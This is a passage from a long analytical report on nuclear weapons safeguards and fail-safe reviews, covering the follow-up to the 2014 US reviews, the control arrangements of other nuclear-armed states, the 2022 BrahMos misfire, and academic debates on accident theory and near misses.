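The cheating also weakens the Minot task force's preferred explanation, which was neglect of the nuclear mission. The task force had found that the missile wings were still tightly focused on that mission and that the Navy's submarine force had changed little since the Cold War, yet the cheating happened at a missile base and in the Navy's nuclear training. Neglect may well explain what happened to the bombers, but more attention to the nuclear mission was not enough if it took the form of exams and inspections.

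The independent reviewers wanted commanders to trust qualified people more. This has a risk, because Minot's crews were qualified and had been using their own judgement when they shortened the check. The reviewers' most useful idea was to have inspectors also report on how well headquarters supported a unit and which procedures got in the way of its work. This would require someone to find out why crews were taking a short cut before they took it with a live warhead.

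### What became of the recommendations

The two reviews and a memorandum from the head of Strategic Command produced 175 recommendations. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts divided these into 247 items, so that a recommendation addressed to both the Air Force and the Navy counted as two. In 2015 the Pentagon also reviewed its nuclear command and communications systems, which led to 13 more recommendations. Congress told its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, to follow the work every year from 2017 to 2021. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) gives these totals:

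| Source of the recommendations | Total | Closed by October 2017 | Closed by August or September 2018 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 reviews | 247 | 77 | 151 | 96 |
| 2015 review of command systems | 13 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Four years after the 2014 reviews, the Pentagon had closed 61 per cent of the items. Before an item could be closed, the armed service or office responsible had to declare it complete. A working group then used performance measures to judge whether the underlying problem had gone away, and two more senior groups had to agree.

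Some closed items show only that the Pentagon acted, not that it fixed the problem. In January 2018 it closed an item on the size and coordination of Air Force inspection teams, after the Air Force had reduced the number of inspectors where it could and combined some inspections. These changes probably saved units time, but they do not show whether commanders had stopped running their units to please inspectors, which was the real complaint. Counting the commanders who had dropped unnecessary personnel paperwork would have been a better test.

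The same month, the Pentagon closed an item on the Navy's readiness reports after submarine commanders began to include more information about staffing and its costs. This made it easier for Washington to see a shortage of sailors, but better reporting could not fix a shortage by itself.

Officials regarded some open items, such as morale and the upkeep of old equipment, as permanent concerns that they would have to keep watching, so an open item was not necessarily a failure. They told GAO that most recommendations would take years to carry out and assess, and that some changes in culture would take years to appear. The hardest items to close therefore included many of those that mattered most in 2014.

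Since late 2016 the armed services have tracked their own progress, a change meant to make them feel responsible for the work. The Pentagon's analysts still assess whether an item is ready to close, but the service that had the problem is the first to judge whether it is solved. The Drell panel had criticised a similar conflict of interest in weapon safety studies.

In 2007 the most senior officer at Air Force headquarters working full time on nuclear matters was a colonel. By 2018 it was a three-star general, and a four-star general led Global Strike Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. Officials at the command said its higher rank had helped it get money and support.

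The Pentagon had also set up a group under the deputy secretary of defense to oversee the nuclear forces. But GAO found that the Pentagon had not properly defined what this group should do or how it should work with the councils that already oversaw the weapons and the command system. The Minot task force had complained that too few senior people were paying attention. Many were now involved, but it was not always clear who was responsible for what. The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations for clarifying these roles.

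### Why computers called for a new fail-safe review

Eight of the 13 recommendations on command systems were still open in August 2018. They dealt with divided responsibility, poor long-term management of equipment, and a lack of training. People outside the government were increasingly worried that hackers might break into the computers that carry warnings and orders.

A deliberate intruder could cause a false warning that is harder to recognise than one caused by a faulty part. Officers recognised the false warning of attack in June 1980 because the numbers made no sense and the screens disagreed. An intruder would try to make the numbers plausible and the screens agree, and could wait for a crisis. An intruder who reached two separate warning sensors could also make both report the same attack.

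A false warning could lead to mistaken use. An intruder might also block a valid order from the president. Forging an order should be harder, because crews check its codes. But investigators reportedly found a back door in the Navy's network in the 1990s, which makes forgery less far-fetched. How well today's systems would resist such an attack is secret.

Sam Nunn, who had campaigned for the 1992 review as a senator, began campaigning for another in early 2020 as co-chair of NTI, working with its chief executive, Ernest Moniz. According to NTI, new risks from cyber technology made another fail-safe review urgent. Congress ordered one in section 1644 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, which became law on 27 December 2021. The Biden administration said in its Nuclear Posture Review of 27 October 2022 that the Pentagon "will commission an independent review" of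 the weapons, the command system and the warning sensors. The future tense suggests that the work had not yet begun.

### Did the law require an advisory committee?

Accounts of the law differ on what form the review had to take. NTI says that the act requires the secretary of defense to charter an independent federal advisory committee. *Authorizing $768 Billion in Defense Spending for Fiscal Year 2022 (S. 1605)*, a summary of the bill by Causes, says only that the secretary would have to conduct a "fail safe" review. The act itself says the review should be conducted "in a manner similar to" the Kirkpatrick committee's. That committee was a federal advisory committee, so NTI's reading is understandable, but the phrase does not by itself require the same kind of committee.

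The difference matters because a federal law sets rules for such committees. The Minot task force worked under that law, and its published report names its members, many of them retired generals and admirals, reproduces its instructions, and lists the people and units it consulted. An informal group of experts might be just as independent, but outsiders would find that harder to check. The Kirkpatrick committee worked under the same law, but most of its findings are still secret, so the legal form does not guarantee openness about results.

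The new review ended in 2024. Its remit was broad enough to cover the danger from cyber attacks, but that does not show what the reviewers found or whether anyone acted on their findings. Members of Congress can ask about secret findings in a closed briefing. The follow-up to the 2014 reviews is a better model for informing everyone else, because the auditors published how many recommendations there were, how many remained open and what officials had done to close some of the others.

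## What do other nuclear-armed states do?

Much less is publicly known about safeguards in the other eight nuclear-armed states than in the United States. Britain and France describe their arrangements in outline. Most of what outsiders know about Russia comes from retired Soviet officers. For China, India and Pakistan, the evidence is mainly official doctrine and analysts' estimates. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about how it controls them.

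| State | Who may order use | Coded locks | Are warheads kept apart from missiles? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president; the roles of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are unclear | Yes, according to researchers and former officers | Not on long-range missiles | Fair for the 1980s, poor for today |
| Britain | The prime minister | None on Trident | No | Good on principles, thin on procedure |
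| France | The president | Details secret | No | Official descriptions only |
| China | The Central Military Commission | Unknown | Mostly, but readiness is rising | Poor |
| India | A council led by the prime minister | Unconfirmed | Traditionally, but this may be changing | Poor to fair |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority | Officials claim them | Probably | Poor |
| Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Very poor |
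| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, by law | Unknown | Unknown | Very poor |

Soviet leaders relied on rules for crews before they had good locks on their weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The submarine's captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The story comes from crew members' recollections decades later, so nobody can be sure how close the captain came to firing.

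According to Bruce Blair, by the 1980s the Soviet General Staff held the codes that unlocked the missiles and could launch many of them by remote signal. This arrangement protected well against a rogue crew but offered little protection against a mistake by the General Staff.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Its main component is a command missile, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The missile flies over the country and broadcasts launch orders to surviving weapons. In a November 1984 test, a command missile's signal launched an intercontinental missile, and the system entered service early the next year.

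The best-known account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system and later described it to the American journalist David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In this account, officers in a deep bunker were to launch the command missiles if three conditions held:

1. The leadership had given permission in advance, during a crisis.
2. The bunker had lost contact with the leadership.
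3. Sensors had detected signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shock or radiation.

In the Soviet Perimeter system, machines gathered the evidence and people launched the command missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other former officials gave conflicting accounts when an American contractor interviewed them for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and at least one described a system that the sensors would trigger on their own once somebody had switched it on. Yarynich knew the equipment and gave a more detailed account, but no official design document is public. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Russia has not explained how the present version works or what its officers can still decide.

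Perimeter has an advantage over launch on warning, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Yarynich thought this made mistaken use less likely.

The weakness is that a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, might satisfy two of the conditions by cutting off the leadership and triggering the sensors. The only other barriers would be the advance permission, which leaders would give in the kind of crisis where mistakes are likely, and the judgement of officers who had no one to consult.

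North Korea has announced a policy that sounds similar. Under a law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or only that officers have standing orders to launch it.

### Britain trusts its crews

A British submarine crew can arm its Trident missiles without anything from outside, whereas an American crew needs a combination from outside to reach the captain's key. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the British submarine's officers control the safes that hold the arming material and a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. The British government worried that under the American system an attack could kill everyone able to authorise a launch and leave a submarine unable to fire.

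This worry makes more sense for Britain than for the United States. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, and a few warheads could destroy London and the main command posts. If that submarine could not fire, Britain could not retaliate, whereas the United States has several submarines at sea as well as bombers and land-based missiles.

Tradition also played a part. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that when officials considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy orders. The programme also reported that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

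In normal circumstances, a British submarine crew would receive an order from the prime minister and check the order's codes, and it would take several people to carry it out. But those people all serve on one submarine under one captain and see the same messages, and no lock would stop them if they agreed to fire without an order.

The prime minister's letter has the same weakness as predelegation, because the captain must decide for himself whether the government still exists before opening the letter. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

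Britain reviews these arrangements internally. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), a summary of talks in London in October 2024, quotes Rear Admiral John Gower, who oversaw the British deterrent from 2008 to 2014. He was responsible for a yearly report on the vulnerability of the whole system. The analysts who did the work reported to him, and he was confident that they were independent of policy.

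British officials told the meeting that they opposed an independent review on the American model. They argued that Britain has only one nuclear weapon system and that the United States already reviews Britain's safeguards every year under a 1958 agreement. They accepted that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers" but thought this might be redundant.

The case for a small, continuous review is reasonable, because a permanent team can notice gradual changes that an occasional committee would miss. But everyone who vouches for the British system has worked in or with it, and ministers cannot discuss the review even with Parliament.

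### France separates the inspectors from the commanders

French safeguards come under a body of rules called the *contrôle gouvernemental*, or government control, which are meant to ensure that only the president can launch a nuclear strike. NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises a meeting in Paris where officials described the rules. A special gendarmerie unit that does not answer to the military chief of staff carries out some of the checks. The officers responsible for using the weapons therefore do not control these inspectors, which avoids the conflict of interest that the Drell panel criticised in American safety studies.

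Staff also report minor problems that could set off a chain of events, even if nothing has yet gone wrong. The government updated the rules in February 2024 because its computer systems were vulnerable, and again in April 2025 to tighten control over subcontractors.

Members of the French parliament can question the armed forces minister about these arrangements, though the details are secret. The officials were surprised to learn that this was unusual elsewhere. They saw no immediate need for an independent review.

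### Keeping warheads and missiles apart

Analysts have long believed that China, India and Pakistan store most of their warheads separately from their missiles in peacetime. This protects against accidents, rogue crews and false warnings, because somebody has to fetch a warhead and fit it before a missile can be used in a nuclear attack.

At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2025, Indian experts argued that India faces fewer daily risks than the United States because it keeps its forces on low alert, with warheads detached. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they said that India can do this because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

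That argument may already be weaker. In 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had deployed 12 of its 190 warheads and might have begun fitting a few to their launchers in peacetime, as Business Today's *Major strategic shift* (2026) reports. The Indian government has not acknowledged the estimate, according to *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, an analysis from the Indian research institute IMPRI.

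Submarines are one reason for the change, because they must carry missiles and warheads together. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, argued that a submarine deters fully only if its captain and senior officers can fire on their own. If India gave them that ability, it would face the same problem as Britain.

War has also made storing warheads separately from their delivery systems less attractive. In the four-day conflict of May 2025, India reportedly struck Pakistani bases that may have housed or supported nuclear weapons. South Asian Voices (2026) warns that in another fast-moving crisis, India might no longer feel able to rely on detached warheads. A country that expects attacks on its storage sites has a reason to assemble its weapons early, which its opponent may see as preparation to use them.

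The National Command Authority, which includes civilian and military leaders, oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Strategic Plans Division manages the weapons from day to day. Pakistani officials have said for years that the weapons have coded locks, but no outsider has been able to check this claim.

### The missile India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that it landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area. No one was hurt. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the missile was unarmed and that Pakistan did not fire back.

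India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. But in August the Air Force said its inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed them.

One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In March 2024 the Air Force told the court that the missile's "combat connectors" had been left plugged into a junction box, as Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports. The inquiry had heard 16 witnesses. The Air Force said the convoy commander should have made sure the connectors were unplugged before the launcher moved. It also said the crew knew the connectors were still plugged in and did not stop the launcher's commander from firing.

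Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, replied that the procedure did not make clear who had to unplug the connectors after a missile's health check. In The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he also claims that the commanding officer changed the mission without telling him, and that the unit demonstrated a mission with three missiles after a briefing that covered one. The Pakistani analyst Kazmi quotes another allegation from Sharma's petition that two other officers overrode on-screen safety messages, including a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Sharma is trying to get his job back, and the Air Force rejects his account of his own role.

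Both sides may be right, since an officer may have ignored rules that were also unclear. Either way, a physical barrier that could have prevented the launch depended on somebody remembering to unplug the missile. NDTV describes the firing as part of a simulation exercise. If the crew thought they were only simulating a launch, they had a reason to dismiss the warnings, much as the crews at Minot skipped their checks because they believed the missiles were inert. The inquiry's full report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the launcher's design as closely as the officers' conduct.

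The accident was dangerous because Pakistan could not know what the missile was carrying, though it is not direct evidence about India's nuclear weapons, which have a separate chain of command. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that a government lawyer told the court in March 2023 that the accident "could have led to a situation of war". He had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending the dismissals, but the admission also embarrassed his own side. Pakistan called for a joint investigation and rejected India's "purported closure" of the matter, as quoted in Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

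### A campaign for reviews everywhere

In March 2020, on the 50th anniversary of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Sam Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct its own fail-safe review. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former officials and experts, repeated the call at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) history of the campaign, lists Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, among the five people who wrote the group's 2023 statement.

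Workshops with Chinese, French and British experts and officials followed in October 2024, and with Indians and Pakistanis in early 2025. The Chinese group met again in October 2025 and the Pakistani group in May 2026. In February 2026, 75 senior figures signed APLN's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), including a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief. Ivanov was not among them, and the only signatory listed under Russia was an independent researcher also listed under Greece. None of the published workshop summaries covers a meeting with Russian experts. This is a serious gap because Russia and the United States own most of the world's nuclear weapons.

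The signatories asked the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to support fail-safe in a joint statement around the treaty's review conference, which began in April 2026. The five governments probably did not issue one. APLN's list of the campaign's documents includes an article from July 2026 but no such statement. The list is only weak evidence of what individual delegations told the conference or wrote in their working papers.

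The main argument for unilateral reviews is that they can go ahead while arms control is stalled. They need no treaty, negotiation or inspectors, and a government can keep the results secret. A state that finds and repairs a dangerous fault makes its neighbours safer even if they never hear of it. Zhu Junwei, a Chinese analyst, called the idea "an opportunity for the world" in the title of a 2024 article. According to APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, writing from Pakistan in July 2026, argued that reviews would help states cope with new technology and become more transparent.

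NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese. One suggested phrase meant managing the consequences of nuclear accidents rather than preventing them.

Pakistani experts raised the harder problem of secrecy. A good review has to uncover weaknesses, and its staff must speak openly to one another, but a rival could exploit anything that leaked. But if everything stays secret, other states cannot tell whether the review took place. In NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the Pakistani participants concluded that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make such safeguards credible. The American participants replied that each government could decide for itself how much to reveal.

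That answer works if the purpose is to find faults, but it is much less convincing as a way to reassure a neighbour, because a careless government could make the same announcement as a careful one.

The United States has not set a helpful example. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) explains that the Biden administration kept its entire 2022–24 review secret, partly because publishing some of it might make other states think they had to publish too. NTI considers this a missed opportunity in some respects. A government could publish a review's terms of reference and its members' names while keeping the findings secret.

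Another objection is that reviews could make dangerous postures look responsible. At the New Delhi meeting, the American participants said that a fail-safe review is independent of nuclear doctrine and posture. A country could then keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, pass its own review and call its arsenal safe. India has long argued for taking weapons off high alert, as South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* notes, so a review that excludes alert levels would not address what India sees as the main danger. Participants at the London meeting also worried that one of the five governments might use its interest in fail-safe for "misdirection".

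The objection is strong against a purely technical review but weaker against the broader version that the Beijing participants discussed, which could cover promises not to use nuclear weapons first and ways to give leaders more time to decide. But governments are likely to find the broader version harder to accept, because it would open their strategy to question as well as their equipment.

The 2026 talks with Pakistani experts produced a more modest proposal. A government could start by reviewing one technology or programme, using a red team to test it against crisis scenarios, and widen the review if the results were useful. In September 2026 Sanjay Mahindru set out a possible review mechanism for India. None of the governments the campaign has approached is known to have ordered an independent review.

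## How far can the safeguards and the reviews be trusted?

There has been no publicly known accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion since the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945. A government that sees no need for an independent review can point to this record, but researchers who study dangerous technologies disagree about how much it proves. Some think a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents almost indefinitely, while others think certain systems will eventually fail however well people run them.

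### Two theories of accidents

The pessimistic view comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous industries. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) argued that two features of a system together make a major accident almost inevitable. One is complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand in time. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving no time to stop and think.

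In September 1980 a technician dropped a tool in the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how the tool bounced off the bottom and pierced the side of the missile, which began to leak fuel. Crews tried to save the missile, but it exploded, though the warhead did not detonate. The accident showed both complexity, because a dropped tool affected a fuel tank it should have had nothing to do with, and tight coupling, because the crews could not stop what followed once fuel was leaking.

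In Perrow's theory, complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite remedies. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, because no rule book covers every surprise, but a tightly coupled system needs central control and quick obedience. Nuclear command needs both, since an officer who sees an odd warning should question it, while a crew that receives a valid order should carry it out at once.

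The optimistic view, high-reliability theory, comes mainly from researchers at Berkeley. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three ran complex, tightly coupled operations with far fewer failures than existing theory predicted. Researchers in this school attribute this record to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

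These findings may not carry over to nuclear weapons. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews do their real job every day and soon see their mistakes. Missile crews have never launched a nuclear attack, and warning officers almost never face a convincing false alarm, so both learn mostly from exercises. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue more generally in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

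### What Sagan found in the records of 1962

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces. He thought this was a hard test for the pessimists' theory, because the forces were well funded, highly disciplined and strongly motivated to avoid an accident. There had been no accidental war to study, so he searched the records for near misses. If the optimists were right, he should have found few serious near misses, backups that worked, and changes made afterwards to prevent similar incidents. Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, called the book the most carefully researched study of nuclear weapons safety ever written.

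Many of the cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Sagan retold three of them in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz:

- At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, because a test was already on the schedule. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and take the launch for the start of an attack.
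- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators arrived after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.
- On 28 October NORAD heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack, just as a satellite came into view near Cuba. Officers discovered the mistake only when Tampa did not explode.

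Some dangers came from aircraft. On the night of 25 October, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the base fence, which he had taken for an intruder, and raised a sabotage alarm. According to Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, the alarm spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off an alarm that told pilots war had begun, and they ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. The two-person rule did not apply in the air, and Sagan told Racket that because each interceptor had a single pilot, only the pilot's training and determination could keep the weapon from being used.

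Two days later an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and both sides sent up fighters. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for disarmament, says the American fighters carried nuclear missiles, which any of the pilots could have fired at his own discretion.

The Tampa alarm is the best evidence that the military failed to learn, because a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens again seventeen years later, in November 1979. Sagan found that commanders had not changed the relevant procedures after the three incidents on his list, and that they repeated some of the same risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

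### How a backup can create a new danger

Sagan's most original case concerns the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. Thule had one of the radars that would give the first warning of a Soviet missile attack. If its link to the United States went dead, officers would not know whether the line had failed or a bomb had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed sensors there to report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own check, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force and carried hydrogen bombs.

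If one of those bombs had produced a large nuclear explosion when the B-52 crashed, the radar would probably have gone silent, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would not have answered its radio. Officers would have had three apparently separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by an American accident. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command had thought of this.

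The bombs' one-point safety worked, so the danger never arose. But flying an armed B-52 there had created another way for a false warning to start, and an unarmed aircraft could have monitored the base just as well. Even after the Pentagon ended airborne alert, the command planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

The Thule problem was a common-cause failure. Like a warhead's two strong links, two independent safeguards that each fail on one in 1,000 of the occasions when they are needed will fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each one's failures have a cause that disables both:

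- Shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Separate failures at the same time: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- Total: about 0.000051, or 1 in 20,000

The two safeguards are now about fifty times more likely to fail together than they first appeared, and nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total risk by less than 2 per cent. If the third safeguard had even a one-in-500,000 chance of causing the accident itself, it would do more harm than good. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 5 to 2.5 per cent would almost halve the risk.

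Engineers seldom know the true share. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 60,000 joint tests without a joint failure to show that both fail together less than once in 20,000 occasions.

Sagan gives a partly political explanation for why organisations keep adding backups. After an accident, leaders need to be seen to act, and a new device may bring the unit that runs it more money and staff. Leaders also prefer to blame an operator, because this is cheaper than changing a procedure and shields the leaders themselves. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report mistakes.

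Sagan did not think the commands were incompetent. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces closing pages in which Sagan wrote that the military had been asked to do the impossible and had done it "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

### The critics' replies

In a 1994 symposium, scholars from both schools argued over whether Sagan had described high-reliability theory fairly. The question matters because a researcher can claim that some organisations are remarkably safe without claiming that they can prevent every accident. Sagan's evidence counts heavily against the second claim but much less against the first.

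None of the near misses ended in a nuclear explosion, but how far that counts in the safeguards' favour depends on what stopped each one. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the warning with data straight from the sensors, a check the system was designed to give them. At Volk Field, a man in a car stopped the mistake from going further. The Tampa alarm ended because no explosion followed, although it also matters that nobody retaliated in the meantime. The 1979 and 1980 cases give some reason to trust the system, but the other two give much less.

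Waltz thought that nuclear-armed states would look after their weapons because they have every incentive to. A country's leaders may have that incentive, but the officers at Malmstrom wanted to be able to fire in a war, and whoever altered the evidence wanted to stay out of trouble.

Sagan later applied his argument about redundancy to the guards at nuclear plants. He suggested that extra guards can share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or make managers overconfident. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of these three effects. In a reply that Sagan accepts, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn argued that such arguments show only that planners need to think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

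Carroll and his colleagues, safety researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the two schools talked past each other because they did not separate reliability from safety. A reliable part does what its designers intended, but a system of reliable parts can still do something terrible, such as carry out a valid order based on a false warning. In the always/never dilemma, reliability mostly helps ensure that weapons always work when properly ordered.

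Perrow's theory also has a weakness, because it treats accidents as inevitable without estimating how often they will happen. It is consistent with an accident every 20 years or every 20,000 years, which would call for very different policies.

### What 81 clean years can prove

The record sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion has been the same every year since 1945, then by the 3/n rule, 81 years without one rule out an annual risk above about 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The true risk may be far lower. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that even a small annual risk matters, because 0.1 per cent a year grows to roughly 10 per cent in a century.

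| Annual risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of at least one explosion in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The chance of a clean record over eight decades is 92 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. This is only modest evidence for the lower risk, even though the next century would look very different under the two.

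The assumption of a constant rate is also plainly wrong. The first bombs had removable cores, the B-52s stopped flying airborne alert in 1968, and October 1962 was more dangerous than an ordinary month. If only the 35 years since the Cold War ended in 1991 resemble the present, the ceiling rises to about 9 per cent a year.

The record has another defect as evidence about the risk of a mistaken launch leading to general nuclear war. Few people would survive such a war, so anyone able to look back will probably find no such launch in the record.

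Confidence that the risk is much lower than these ceilings therefore has to come from other evidence, mainly the engineering of the warheads and how people and machines behaved when something went wrong.

### Was it luck?

Near misses help because analysts can separate how often something goes badly wrong from how likely the last barrier is to fail when it does. Serious incidents are much easier to count than nuclear explosions. Investigators can also learn from near misses which barriers failed and which remained.

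But scholars do not agree on what to count. Borrie reproduces a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002, compiled by Chatham House, a London research institute. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation and, separately, 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered using them. Tertrais's *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents.

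Chatham House concluded in 2014 that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". Tertrais looked at much of the same history and disagreed. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and argued that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and responsible.

Most of this disagreement is about how likely a typical incident was to end in nuclear use. If the chance was 1 per cent, the world had an 88 per cent chance of getting through all 13 incidents on the Chatham House list, and needed no special luck. If it was 10 per cent, the chance of getting through them all was only 25 per cent. The fact that none of the 13 ended in nuclear use does not settle the disagreement, because it rules out only a chance above about 21 per cent per incident. These figures also assume that the incidents were independent, which they were not, since four of them date from the autumn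 of 1962.

Estimates made at the time are not much better. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at "between one in three and even", then asks how serious the danger really was. Kennedy knew things that historians learned only decades later, but he did not know everything the Soviet leaders were thinking. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, accepts that the Cuban crisis posed a real threat of thermonuclear war but says there has arguably been none since.

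Both sides give people much of the credit. Chatham House says that individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, and Tertrais says that people were prudent. It is harder to know whether the next person would do the same. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning he received in 1983. If most officers would have passed it on as genuine, it was luck that he was on duty, but if most would have doubted it too, his decision was a safeguard of a kind, because selection, training and the fear of nuclear war would produce it again.

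The armed forces could partly test how reliably crews reject false warnings by giving many crews the same convincing one in an exercise and counting how many reject it. This would be imperfect, because people who suspect an exercise may behave differently, but it would be better evidence than Petrov's single case. However, if commanders punished crews for the wrong answer, crews would soon just give the answer they thought their commanders wanted.

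### What makes a review worth trusting

Reviews are themselves safeguards, so they can fail for the same reasons. Two review teams do not give independent opinions if their members trained in the same laboratories and use the same data. Suppose one team finds ten faults, a second finds 12, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's ten faults, so it seems to catch about 60 per cent, and the total is probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about four still to be found. But if both teams overlook the same kind of fault, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

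Including outsiders with different training helps to avoid conflicts of interest, and they may also notice dangers that insiders have accepted or overlooked, as the Fletcher committee did in 1961 when it examined Minuteman's launch controls. The Drell panel proposed that Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's warheads. The laboratories were rivals, but both had relied on the same kind of two-dimensional calculation, which later proved misleading.

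Independent reviewers are of little use unless they can see what people actually do. The Malmstrom investigators examined altered evidence, and a committee that read only their report would have been reassured. Chatham House warns that harsh inspections and punishments can make staff afraid to report errors and lead commanders to cover them up. Reviewers therefore need to watch ordinary work and talk to junior staff who will not suffer for being honest.

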